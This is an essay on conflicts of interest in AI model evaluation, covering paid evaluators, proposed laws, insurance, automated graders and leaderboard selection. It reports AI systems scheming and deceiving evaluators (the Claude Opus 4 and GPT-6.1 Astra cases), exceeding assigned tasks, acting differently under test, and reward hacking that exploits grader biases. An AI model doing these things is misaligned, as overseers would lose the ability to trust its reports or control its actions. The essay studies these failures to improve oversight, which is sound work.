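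Developers sometimes publish evaluators' unfavourable findings. In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived too readily. Banks did not usually publish credit ratings they disliked. The example is limited evidence of Apollo's independence, because Anthropic decided what to publish and had changed the model by then. But Apollo risked displeasing a client, and it has kept working with developers.

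Exposure would probably harm an evaluator more, relative to its size, than it harmed the rating agencies. S&P and Moody's survived 2008 partly because laws and contracts required their ratings, and no AI evaluator has that protection yet. But the people who write the reports may have other interests. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some evaluators' staff come from AI companies and may still own shares in them, while others may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. An analyst in either position could gain from a lenient report even if it harmed the organisation.

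### What developers do not know about their own models

A bank could sell a weak mortgage security and leave most of the losses to its buyers, but an AI developer keeps its model and has to deal with the lawsuits, thefts or embarrassment that a hidden fault may cause. The developer therefore has a reason to want an accurate evaluation, at least in private. Companies already pay penetration testers to break into their computer systems and give them a detailed list of weaknesses to fix. A developer that cannot predict how its own model will behave can benefit from an evaluator in the same way.

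A developer has much less reason to want a candid evaluation when the results will be public. Payment by the developer may therefore bias the evaluator's published summary more than its private report, which it may affect little. A developer that expects to have to publish everything might also order fewer tests, like the drug company that cut back its studies of side effects.

Developers often know more about a model than outside evaluators do, because their internal teams have far more staff, time and computing power. The market therefore falls between Lizzeri's model, in which sellers know everything, and the models in which they know nothing. Celik and Strausz find that a monopoly certifier produces too little hard information when its fees are not allowed to depend on the result. Their finding could apply here, since recent American bills contain such a ban. The ban is still a sensible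 protection against bribery.

### Whether anybody has measured inflation

No published study appears to have tested whether paid evaluators of frontier models inflate their results. The argument that they do rests on incentives, restrictive contracts and a few known conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues write only that evaluators "may face implicit pressure", and the evidence does not yet support a stronger claim.

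Researchers could use two methods from earlier studies to measure how payment affects evaluations. A second team could repeat a random sample of evaluations with the same access, as engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Or researchers could compare paid and unpaid evaluations of the same model, much as Jiang and colleagues compared ratings from Moody's and S&P when only one of the agencies charged issuers. Either method would require developers to cooperate, voluntarily or by law, and because there are so few developers, the results would be less precise than those for bonds.

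Until someone does this, the analogy is most persuasive where the developer controls the time, scope and publication of the tests, and least persuasive where outsiders can repeat them on a public model.

### Who chooses and who pays under the new laws

Outside evaluation is becoming less voluntary in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Several laws and bills would go further. Many of them use independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses to assess developers against specified safety outcomes.

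| Design and status in December 2026 | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What certification brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July; since revised, not law | The developer; the largest must pick a licensed IVO | The developer; pay may not depend on the result | Compliance with a legal duty |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The government, which would place its own evaluators inside companies | Presumably the government | No certificate to buy |
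| Connecticut's pilot, enacted | The developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Typically the developer | Help in court, but no full protection |
| California's SB 813, failed | Typically the developer, from accredited bodies | Typically the developer | Protection from liability for harm |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | Nobody; the developer assesses itself | The developer | Permission to sell in the EU |
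| EU AI Act, systems that need a notified body | Usually the developer, from accredited bodies | The developer | Permission to sell in the EU |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. The July text (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety rules. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other. The developer would have to publish the auditor's report and justify any redactions.

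Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether those safety rules are adequate. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard gives an IVO wide discretion. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A developer could lose far more from one such finding than it pays in fees, so it would have a strong reason to choose its IVO carefully.

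The bill contains some protection against this. PolicyRisk notes that an IVO would need to show independence from the AI industry and could lose its licence if it stopped being independent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs remained independent.

The fee rule does less because, like the flat fees that the rating agencies agreed to in 2008, it leaves a dissatisfied client free to hire somebody else next time. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers has a similar rule, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

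Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July version, would not override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A third bill, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before an advanced model is released.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies mostly on self-assessment. The developer of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, usually checks its own compliance. Some biometric systems, and some AI in products such as medical devices, need a certificate from a notified body, a private assessor accredited by a government. The developer normally chooses and pays this body. To discourage developers from shopping around, the Act requires an applicant to declare that it has not applied to another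 notified body, a rule that issuers of mortgage securities did not face. The bodies also tell one another about refusals.

A separate part of the Act covers frontier models. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, which helps them show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign commit to getting independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Many had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese developers had not.

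### Competing private verifiers

The idea behind IVOs comes partly from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the reasoning before criticising it. Legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and fixed rules soon become outdated. Hadfield therefore proposes that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators, whose services developers would have to buy. Competition would push these regulators to find better and cheaper ways of achieving those outcomes.

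The policy analyst Dean Ball prefers a voluntary version. Developers who earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, as *Liability for misuse of models* explains.

The non-profit Fathom has turned these ideas into model legislation. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the developer, the tester and the body that sets the standard should all be separate. Fathom wants IVOs to examine models with their own tools, so their reports should be more than a review of the developer's paperwork. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that simply paying CAISI to run the tests would not work because the necessary tests do not exist yet. If so, several organisations trying different methods might make faster progress than one agency.

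One objection is that verifiers would compete for developers' business by being lenient, as some garages do with emissions tests. The Institute for Law and AI calls this conflict of interest the key flaw in the current proposals.

Lizzeri's result that competition can lead to full disclosure offers only limited reassurance, because it depends on buyers penalising vague certificates. If the law gives every licensed IVO's certificate the same effect, a developer gains no legal advantage by choosing a stricter one. Protection from lawsuits, as under SB 813, would make this worse by turning the certificate into a regulatory licence. Connecticut's pilot creates a weaker licence, because its certificate helps the developer in court but doesn't settle the case.

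Fathom partly accepts the objection. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and says a competitive market suits the voluntary tier better. It leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. CAISI would then need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release, and this approach would give up the experimentation that Hadfield wants from competition.

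One compromise would be to keep several private verifiers, paid by developers, but let the regulator assign them. Senator Franken proposed a similar plan for rating agencies. The regulator would not have to assign verifiers at random if some risks require specialists.

### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage, so it has a direct financial reason to assess the developer accurately. A rating agency that underestimated a risk usually lost only some of its reputation.

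An insurer may also have a reason to improve safety across the industry. A related post from the Institute for Law and AI points out that making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours. The owner has no financial reason to count that benefit, but a company that insures the whole neighbourhood does. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers could profit from safety research that none of them would pay for alone.

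Trout (2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*) favours requiring developers to buy cover from a specialised insurer or a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Trout would not let them rely on a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. With a captive, the developer would in effect be assessing itself again. Members of a mutual pay for one another's losses, so each has a reason to object if another is careless. Trout has worked for a company that sells AI insurance, though that company did not fund the research.

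The main objection is that insurers do not want this business. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Insurers have little data on how often AI causes losses or how large they could be. They also cannot see how their customers use AI or whether the promised safeguards exist. One faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, much as one housing slump hit thousands of mortgage securities.

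Limits on cover also weaken an insurer's incentive to investigate. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance. Suppose a developer with that much cover has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and a thorough evaluation would halve the risk. The evaluation would save society an average of $50 million a year but the insurer only $1.5 million, so the insurer would not pay more than that for it. A higher limit would give the insurer more reason to investigate, but few insurers could afford to cover a catastrophe in full.

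AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds to raise larger sums. A developer would pay investors regular interest, and the investors would lose their money if a defined AI disaster occurred. But small investors would have little reason to inspect a developer's models themselves, and might well ask a rating agency to do it.

Having money at stake does not guarantee good judgement either. Before 2008, the insurer AIG promised to cover losses on CDOs. It misjudged the risk and needed a government rescue. AIG could collect premiums for years before the losses arrived, and an insurer of AI risks could do the same.

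Insurance and outside evaluation can also support each other. CSIS recommends that governments license IVOs so that insurers can find out what they are covering. An IVO would have better incentives working for the insurer than for the developer, because the insurer loses money if the report is too favorable.

### Accreditation

Langenbucher would require AI evaluators to be accredited and to meet independence rules modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies. Each developer would need something like a corporate board's audit committee, with enough technical and legal expertise to understand the evaluator's findings.

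Langenbucher also proposes two levels of disclosure. Evaluators would publish their testing methods and standards in general terms, and give each developer or product a short certificate or score. The results would be easy to read without revealing confidential details. This could be a sensible compromise, since Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that a coarse grade can inform the public better than an exact one if it attracts more applicants. That advantage disappears if certification is compulsory, because every developer has to apply.

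Others have proposed making financial gatekeepers pay for the harm their clients cause, even if the gatekeepers were not careless. Langenbucher argues that this would not suit AI. An auditor can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but the rules and tests for AI are still changing. An evaluator that faced unlimited claims might refuse the work or protect itself by being too pessimistic, as rating agencies did after the Dodd-Frank Act.

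The weakness of accreditation is that the developer may still choose and pay the evaluator. An accreditor can check an evaluator's qualifications and organisation, but not whether each report is honest. Gujarat's pollution auditors needed licences too, and the regulator still found their reports useless. Notified bodies have also failed. TÜV Rheinland, a German one, had certified the quality controls of PIP, a French company that used industrial silicone in breast implants until inspectors caught it in 2010. Accreditation would probably work better if a government team repeated some of the tests.

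### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion. Five developers paying $30 million each would provide $150 million, more than the budget of the UK AI Security Institute. The fund would also rotate evaluators so that none became too close to a developer, and give them a protected way to report interference.

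This proposal deals with payment and choice together, as the Gujarat experiment did, so it has better evidence than the other proposals. But that evidence comes from factories, and Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend any payment model for AI until there is more research. They mention a compulsory levy, payments from large business customers and a fund run by a regulator as other possibilities.

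Koivula and Tlaie would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That could get the fund running quickly, but developers who dislike its evaluators could stop contributing, and those outside the forum would pay nothing. A compulsory levy would solve both problems. The fund's managers would also need a way to judge the evaluators' work, perhaps by repeating the tests on a sample of models.

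Even with a compulsory levy, the developer would still control the evaluator's access. An evaluator chosen and paid by the fund would learn little if the developer gave it three days with a nearly finished model and no internal records. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give auditors a legal right to the materials, staff and systems they reasonably need, which a fund could not secure by itself.

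## When AI developers build the grader or choose which scores to publish

Developers also test their own models and publish the scores without a third-party certifier. This means they can't use a fee as a bribe or threaten to take their business to a competing agency. But they have no reputation as certifiers apart from the reputation of their products, and they alone decide which results the public sees.

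Bolton and colleagues' model, in which fees and large clients corrupt the certifier, therefore does not apply. Strausz's comparison of sellers with certifiers does apply, but less strongly, because the seller that vouched for its own goods was tempted to lie by how rarely it made a sale, and AI developers sell access to their models every day.

The findings on selection apply in full, because they require only a seller who sees several results and publishes the best. Unravelling could correct for this if readers assumed the worst about every missing score, but they would have to know which tests the developer had run. The law can also grant a regulatory licence to self-assessment, as the EU's AI Act does for most high-risk systems. And developers can make honest mistakes, as the rating agencies often did.

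### How an automated grader works

A program can check some answers, such as the result of a calculation or code that must pass a set of tests. Judging a medical explanation takes more discretion, and human experts are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often use an automated grader, an AI model that scores a model's outputs.

The grader receives a question, one or two answers, and instructions for judging them. It may pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or decide whether an answer meets each criterion in a list, called a rubric. A program then adds up the verdicts. Developers can also use the verdicts in training, as a reward that the training process tries to increase.

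Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Two graders pass every correct answer, but they also pass some wrong ones. A grader independent of the model passes 10 percent of the wrong answers, while one closely related to the model passes 40 percent.

| | Independent grader | Related grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers passed | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong answers passed | 20 | 80 |
| Total certified | 820 | 880 |
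| Share of certified answers that are correct | 97.6% | 90.9% |

The related grader gives the model a higher score, but a pass from it is weaker evidence that an answer is right. It can also reverse a ranking. If the independent grader grades a competitor's model that gets 840 answers right, it also passes 16 of the 160 wrong answers, for a score of 856. The competitor's model then ranks below the weaker model, which scored 880 with the related grader.

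### Separating favouritism from quality

A grader that prefers its own answers may be right to do so, since a strong model often does give the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates deserved from undeserved preference by using tasks with known answers. It found that much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was deserved, and that undeserved preference persisted mainly where the grader had done the task badly itself. For tasks with no answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the grader's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of the same answers.

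In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 graders on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed. For each grader, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

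On coding problems, the ratio was about 1.8 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B and 20 for OpenAI's GPT-5. One large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a ratio below 1. On simple writing instructions, all but one ratio was above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two graders.

The ratio of 20 sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5's verdicts on the coding tests were 97 percent accurate and it made few mistakes of any kind. The ratio might also be high because GPT-5 fails only on difficult problems, where any grader would struggle to spot the error. To check this, the researchers compared answers of similar difficulty. The ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in every group except the easiest, where it fell to zero.

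They also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria that call for judgement, with the majority verdict of five graders as the reference. After allowing for each grader's general strictness, GPT-5 overrated itself by more than 4 points out of 100, and a small Gemma model from Google overrated itself by nearly 11. Meta's Llama models showed no strong favouritism. These figures are less certain than those for code, because the five reference graders can be wrong too.

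Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found another explanation for much of the earlier evidence that graders favour their own answers. A model that gets a question wrong may also be unsure which of two answers is better. It will then sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by chance, and a researcher may count those votes as favouritism. To test this, they replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and had the grader vote again.

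Across 37,448 comparisons, this kind of uncertainty accounted for about 90 percent of the apparent self-preference. The rest varied by model. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers 19 percentage points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers, while several other models showed no excess. Most models in this study were older than those Pombal and colleagues tested, and the models in this study chose between two answers instead of checking criteria.

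The control for difficulty in Pombal and colleagues' study only partly answers this objection, because it measures how hard an answer was for all 12 graders to judge, not for GPT-5 in particular. Some of GPT-5's high ratio may come from programming errors that it makes and then fails to notice when grading. This blind spot inflates the final score as much as favouritism does, so the cause hardly matters to someone reading the score. It matters more for the remedy, since hiding who wrote an answer could reduce favouritism but would not fix a blind spot.

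Tests on stored answers may also understate how lenient a model will be when a developer uses it to monitor its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports experiments on ten frontier models, which often rated an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated.

### Graders from the same family and from competitors

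A developer could use a different model as the grader, but the two may still be related, because developers often train one model on text that another has written. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a grader favours models trained on its own text. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The copies then competed in pairs, graded by the two models that had written their training text.

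If a copy wins 60 percent of comparisons when its own teacher grades them and 40 percent when the other teacher does, its own teacher's figure is 20 percent above the average of 50 percent. This excess averaged 24 to 28 percent when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, but was close to zero when they were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The questions had no answer key, so the excess shows that the graders disagreed in a suspicious pattern, but not which of them was wrong.

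Models with no known connection also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33 percent of the time.

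The researchers then used some of the models as graders. Each grader marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on 400 pairs of answers. Each model picked the better answer 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. If n graders have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent graders. For these three models, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about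 1.4 independent graders.

Adding weaker models can make a panel of graders more independent. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent graders, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, versus 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. A developer that uses a competitor's model as the grader therefore removes one source of bias but keeps many of the errors that the models share.

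### Training a model against its grader

Training can raise a grader's error rate even when nobody intends to deceive. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, the grader's biases and random noise. Training pushes up the total score, which can rise because the answers improve or because they fit the grader's biases more closely.

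In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose the grader at first passes 20 of the 200 wrong ones, or 10 percent. The other 180 earn no reward, so training changes the model's behaviour mostly on those questions. Suppose it turns 45 of them into correct answers and another 45 into wrong answers that the grader accepts. The model now gives 845 correct answers and 155 wrong ones, of which 65 pass. The share of wrong answers that pass has risen from 10 to 42 percent, though the grader has not changed. The model gives 45 more correct answers than before, but its score has risen by twice as much, from 820 to 910.

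Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues observed this process at the data company Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small model to meet lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers, and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and how many of these the whole panel rejected.

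With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the rejected share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not trend upwards. The graders often passed answers that covered only one of two required points. The panel's members probably share some errors with the graders, so the rise is more informative than the exact percentages.

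Using a strong grader did not make up for incomplete criteria. Graders that used the list of criteria preferred the trained model, but graders without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. A developer can thus honestly report progress on its own list while its product gets worse in ways the list does not cover.

Testing on new questions removes some kinds of error but not others. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". One grader accepted a random 35 percent of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 percent of the models' wrong answers to the training questions, because the models had memorised the ones that earned a reward. On new questions it accepted 35 to 36 percent, about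 the same as its original rate.

Grading mistakes about a whole kind of question did carry over to the trained models. A strict grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, one of the models refused to answer 98 percent of the new questions of this kind that it could answer before. A majority vote of five graders caused nearly the same loss, because the graders made the same mistakes.

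This grader was too strict, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that undeserved passes spread in the same way. But the style of answers also carried over to new questions, where the models gave longer answers in all eight runs when a grader had rewarded length.

### Publishing the best of several scores

Even if the grader is perfect, a developer can test many versions of a model and publish the best score. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The site turns the votes into a score for each model.

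*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that some developers had tested many versions anonymously and could choose to publish only the one they liked best. In early 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10. The public leaderboard showed scores only for models that developers had released, so readers could not tell how many other versions a developer had tested.

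The study's estimates of the gain are inconsistent. Its summary of a simulation gives about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20 versions. In the study's small live test, two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points or more, so the gap between the identical copies could easily be due to luck. That supports the claim that a developer can exploit luck, but one pair of copies is not enough to estimate how much developers typically gain by doing so. The study's lead authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

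Arena replied that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores in their simulation. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It added that any developer could test private versions, and that Cohere had tested nine pre-release models since January 2025.

The calculation for the best of several honest ratings suggests a gain between the two sides' figures. If each score has a 95 percent margin of error of 21 points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 21 points too high on average. Fresh votes on the released model would remove that luck, but the developer would still have the advantage of having picked the version that Arena's voters like most. Arena considers such selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but the voters' favourite may not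 be the most accurate or safest version.

As of April 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let developers test several versions of a model in private, see the results and withdraw any version. If a model's votes date from before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. A developer that gives Arena's users early access to a model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Singh and colleagues had called for a ban on withdrawing scores and a fixed limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time, but the rules include neither.

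Arena now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. In January 2026 the company, then called LMArena, said OpenAI, Google and xAI were among the developers using its evaluations. The Next Web (2026) reports that by June its paid evaluations were earning $100 million a year from AI developers and other businesses, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay by usage, so this income could fall quickly if a few large developers left.

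Arena therefore has a conflict of interest much like a rating agency's, but less room for judgement. The public casts the votes, and Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its data, so outsiders could probably detect a favour to one client. Arena has more freedom in setting the rules. Every developer can run unlimited private tests, but this most helps those that can afford to build many versions, which are likely to be Arena's largest customers.

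### The case for grading in-house

A developer's own staff can test a model throughout training, with full access to its internal workings and written reasoning, which outside evaluators seldom get. Automated graders make this testing fast enough to repeat after every change. The developer also avoids much of the cost of a fault by finding it before release.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer's own tests can stop a release. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in tasks done without human help. In internal tests, the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t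 Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

The decision had a commercial cost, so it is good evidence that internal tests can be more than a formality. The cost was lower because OpenAI already had a new model to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month. A single case cannot show how often developers act on bad results, because overruled warnings, unlike cancelled launches, may never become public.

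The faults in this case would also have troubled OpenAI's own customers. A developer has less reason to look for faults that would mainly harm people who aren't its customers, or that nobody could trace back to its model.

### What outsiders would need

Outsiders checking a developer's grading would first need a set of answers whose quality they had established themselves. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure graders' accuracy and the mistakes they share. Kim and colleagues advise doing this separately for each combination of model and grader, since the same grader can be strict with one model and lenient with another.

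Once outsiders know how often a grader passes wrong answers, they can correct the score. If the grader passes every correct answer and a share f of wrong ones, and the score is s, the true share of correct answers is (s − f) / (1 − f). For the related grader in the first example, this gives (0.88 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.80, which matches the true share in that example.

The check can be small. If experts re-marked a random sample of 200 passing answers, they would expect to find about 5 errors with the independent grader and 18 with the related one. They would have to choose the sample themselves and repeat the check after further training, because the grader's error rate can rise. The questions should be new to the model and kept secret from the developer. The sample should include enough questions of each important kind, since Yue and Vance found that overall accuracy and refusal rates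 did not reveal the loss of a whole category.

Outsiders would also need to know which version of the grader the developer used, what instructions and criteria it followed, and whether the developer had trained the model on that grader's verdicts or text. To correct for selective publication, they would need a complete count of the versions and test runs, preferably from a log that the developer could not edit after seeing the results. And they would need proof that the tested model is the one the public gets.

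This approach works best for questions whose answers experts can agree on. A trusted set is much harder to build for a claim such as "this model would not deceive its operators", because experts may disagree about what counts as deception, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. For such claims, outsiders would have to run their own tests on the model as well as regrade the developer's tests.
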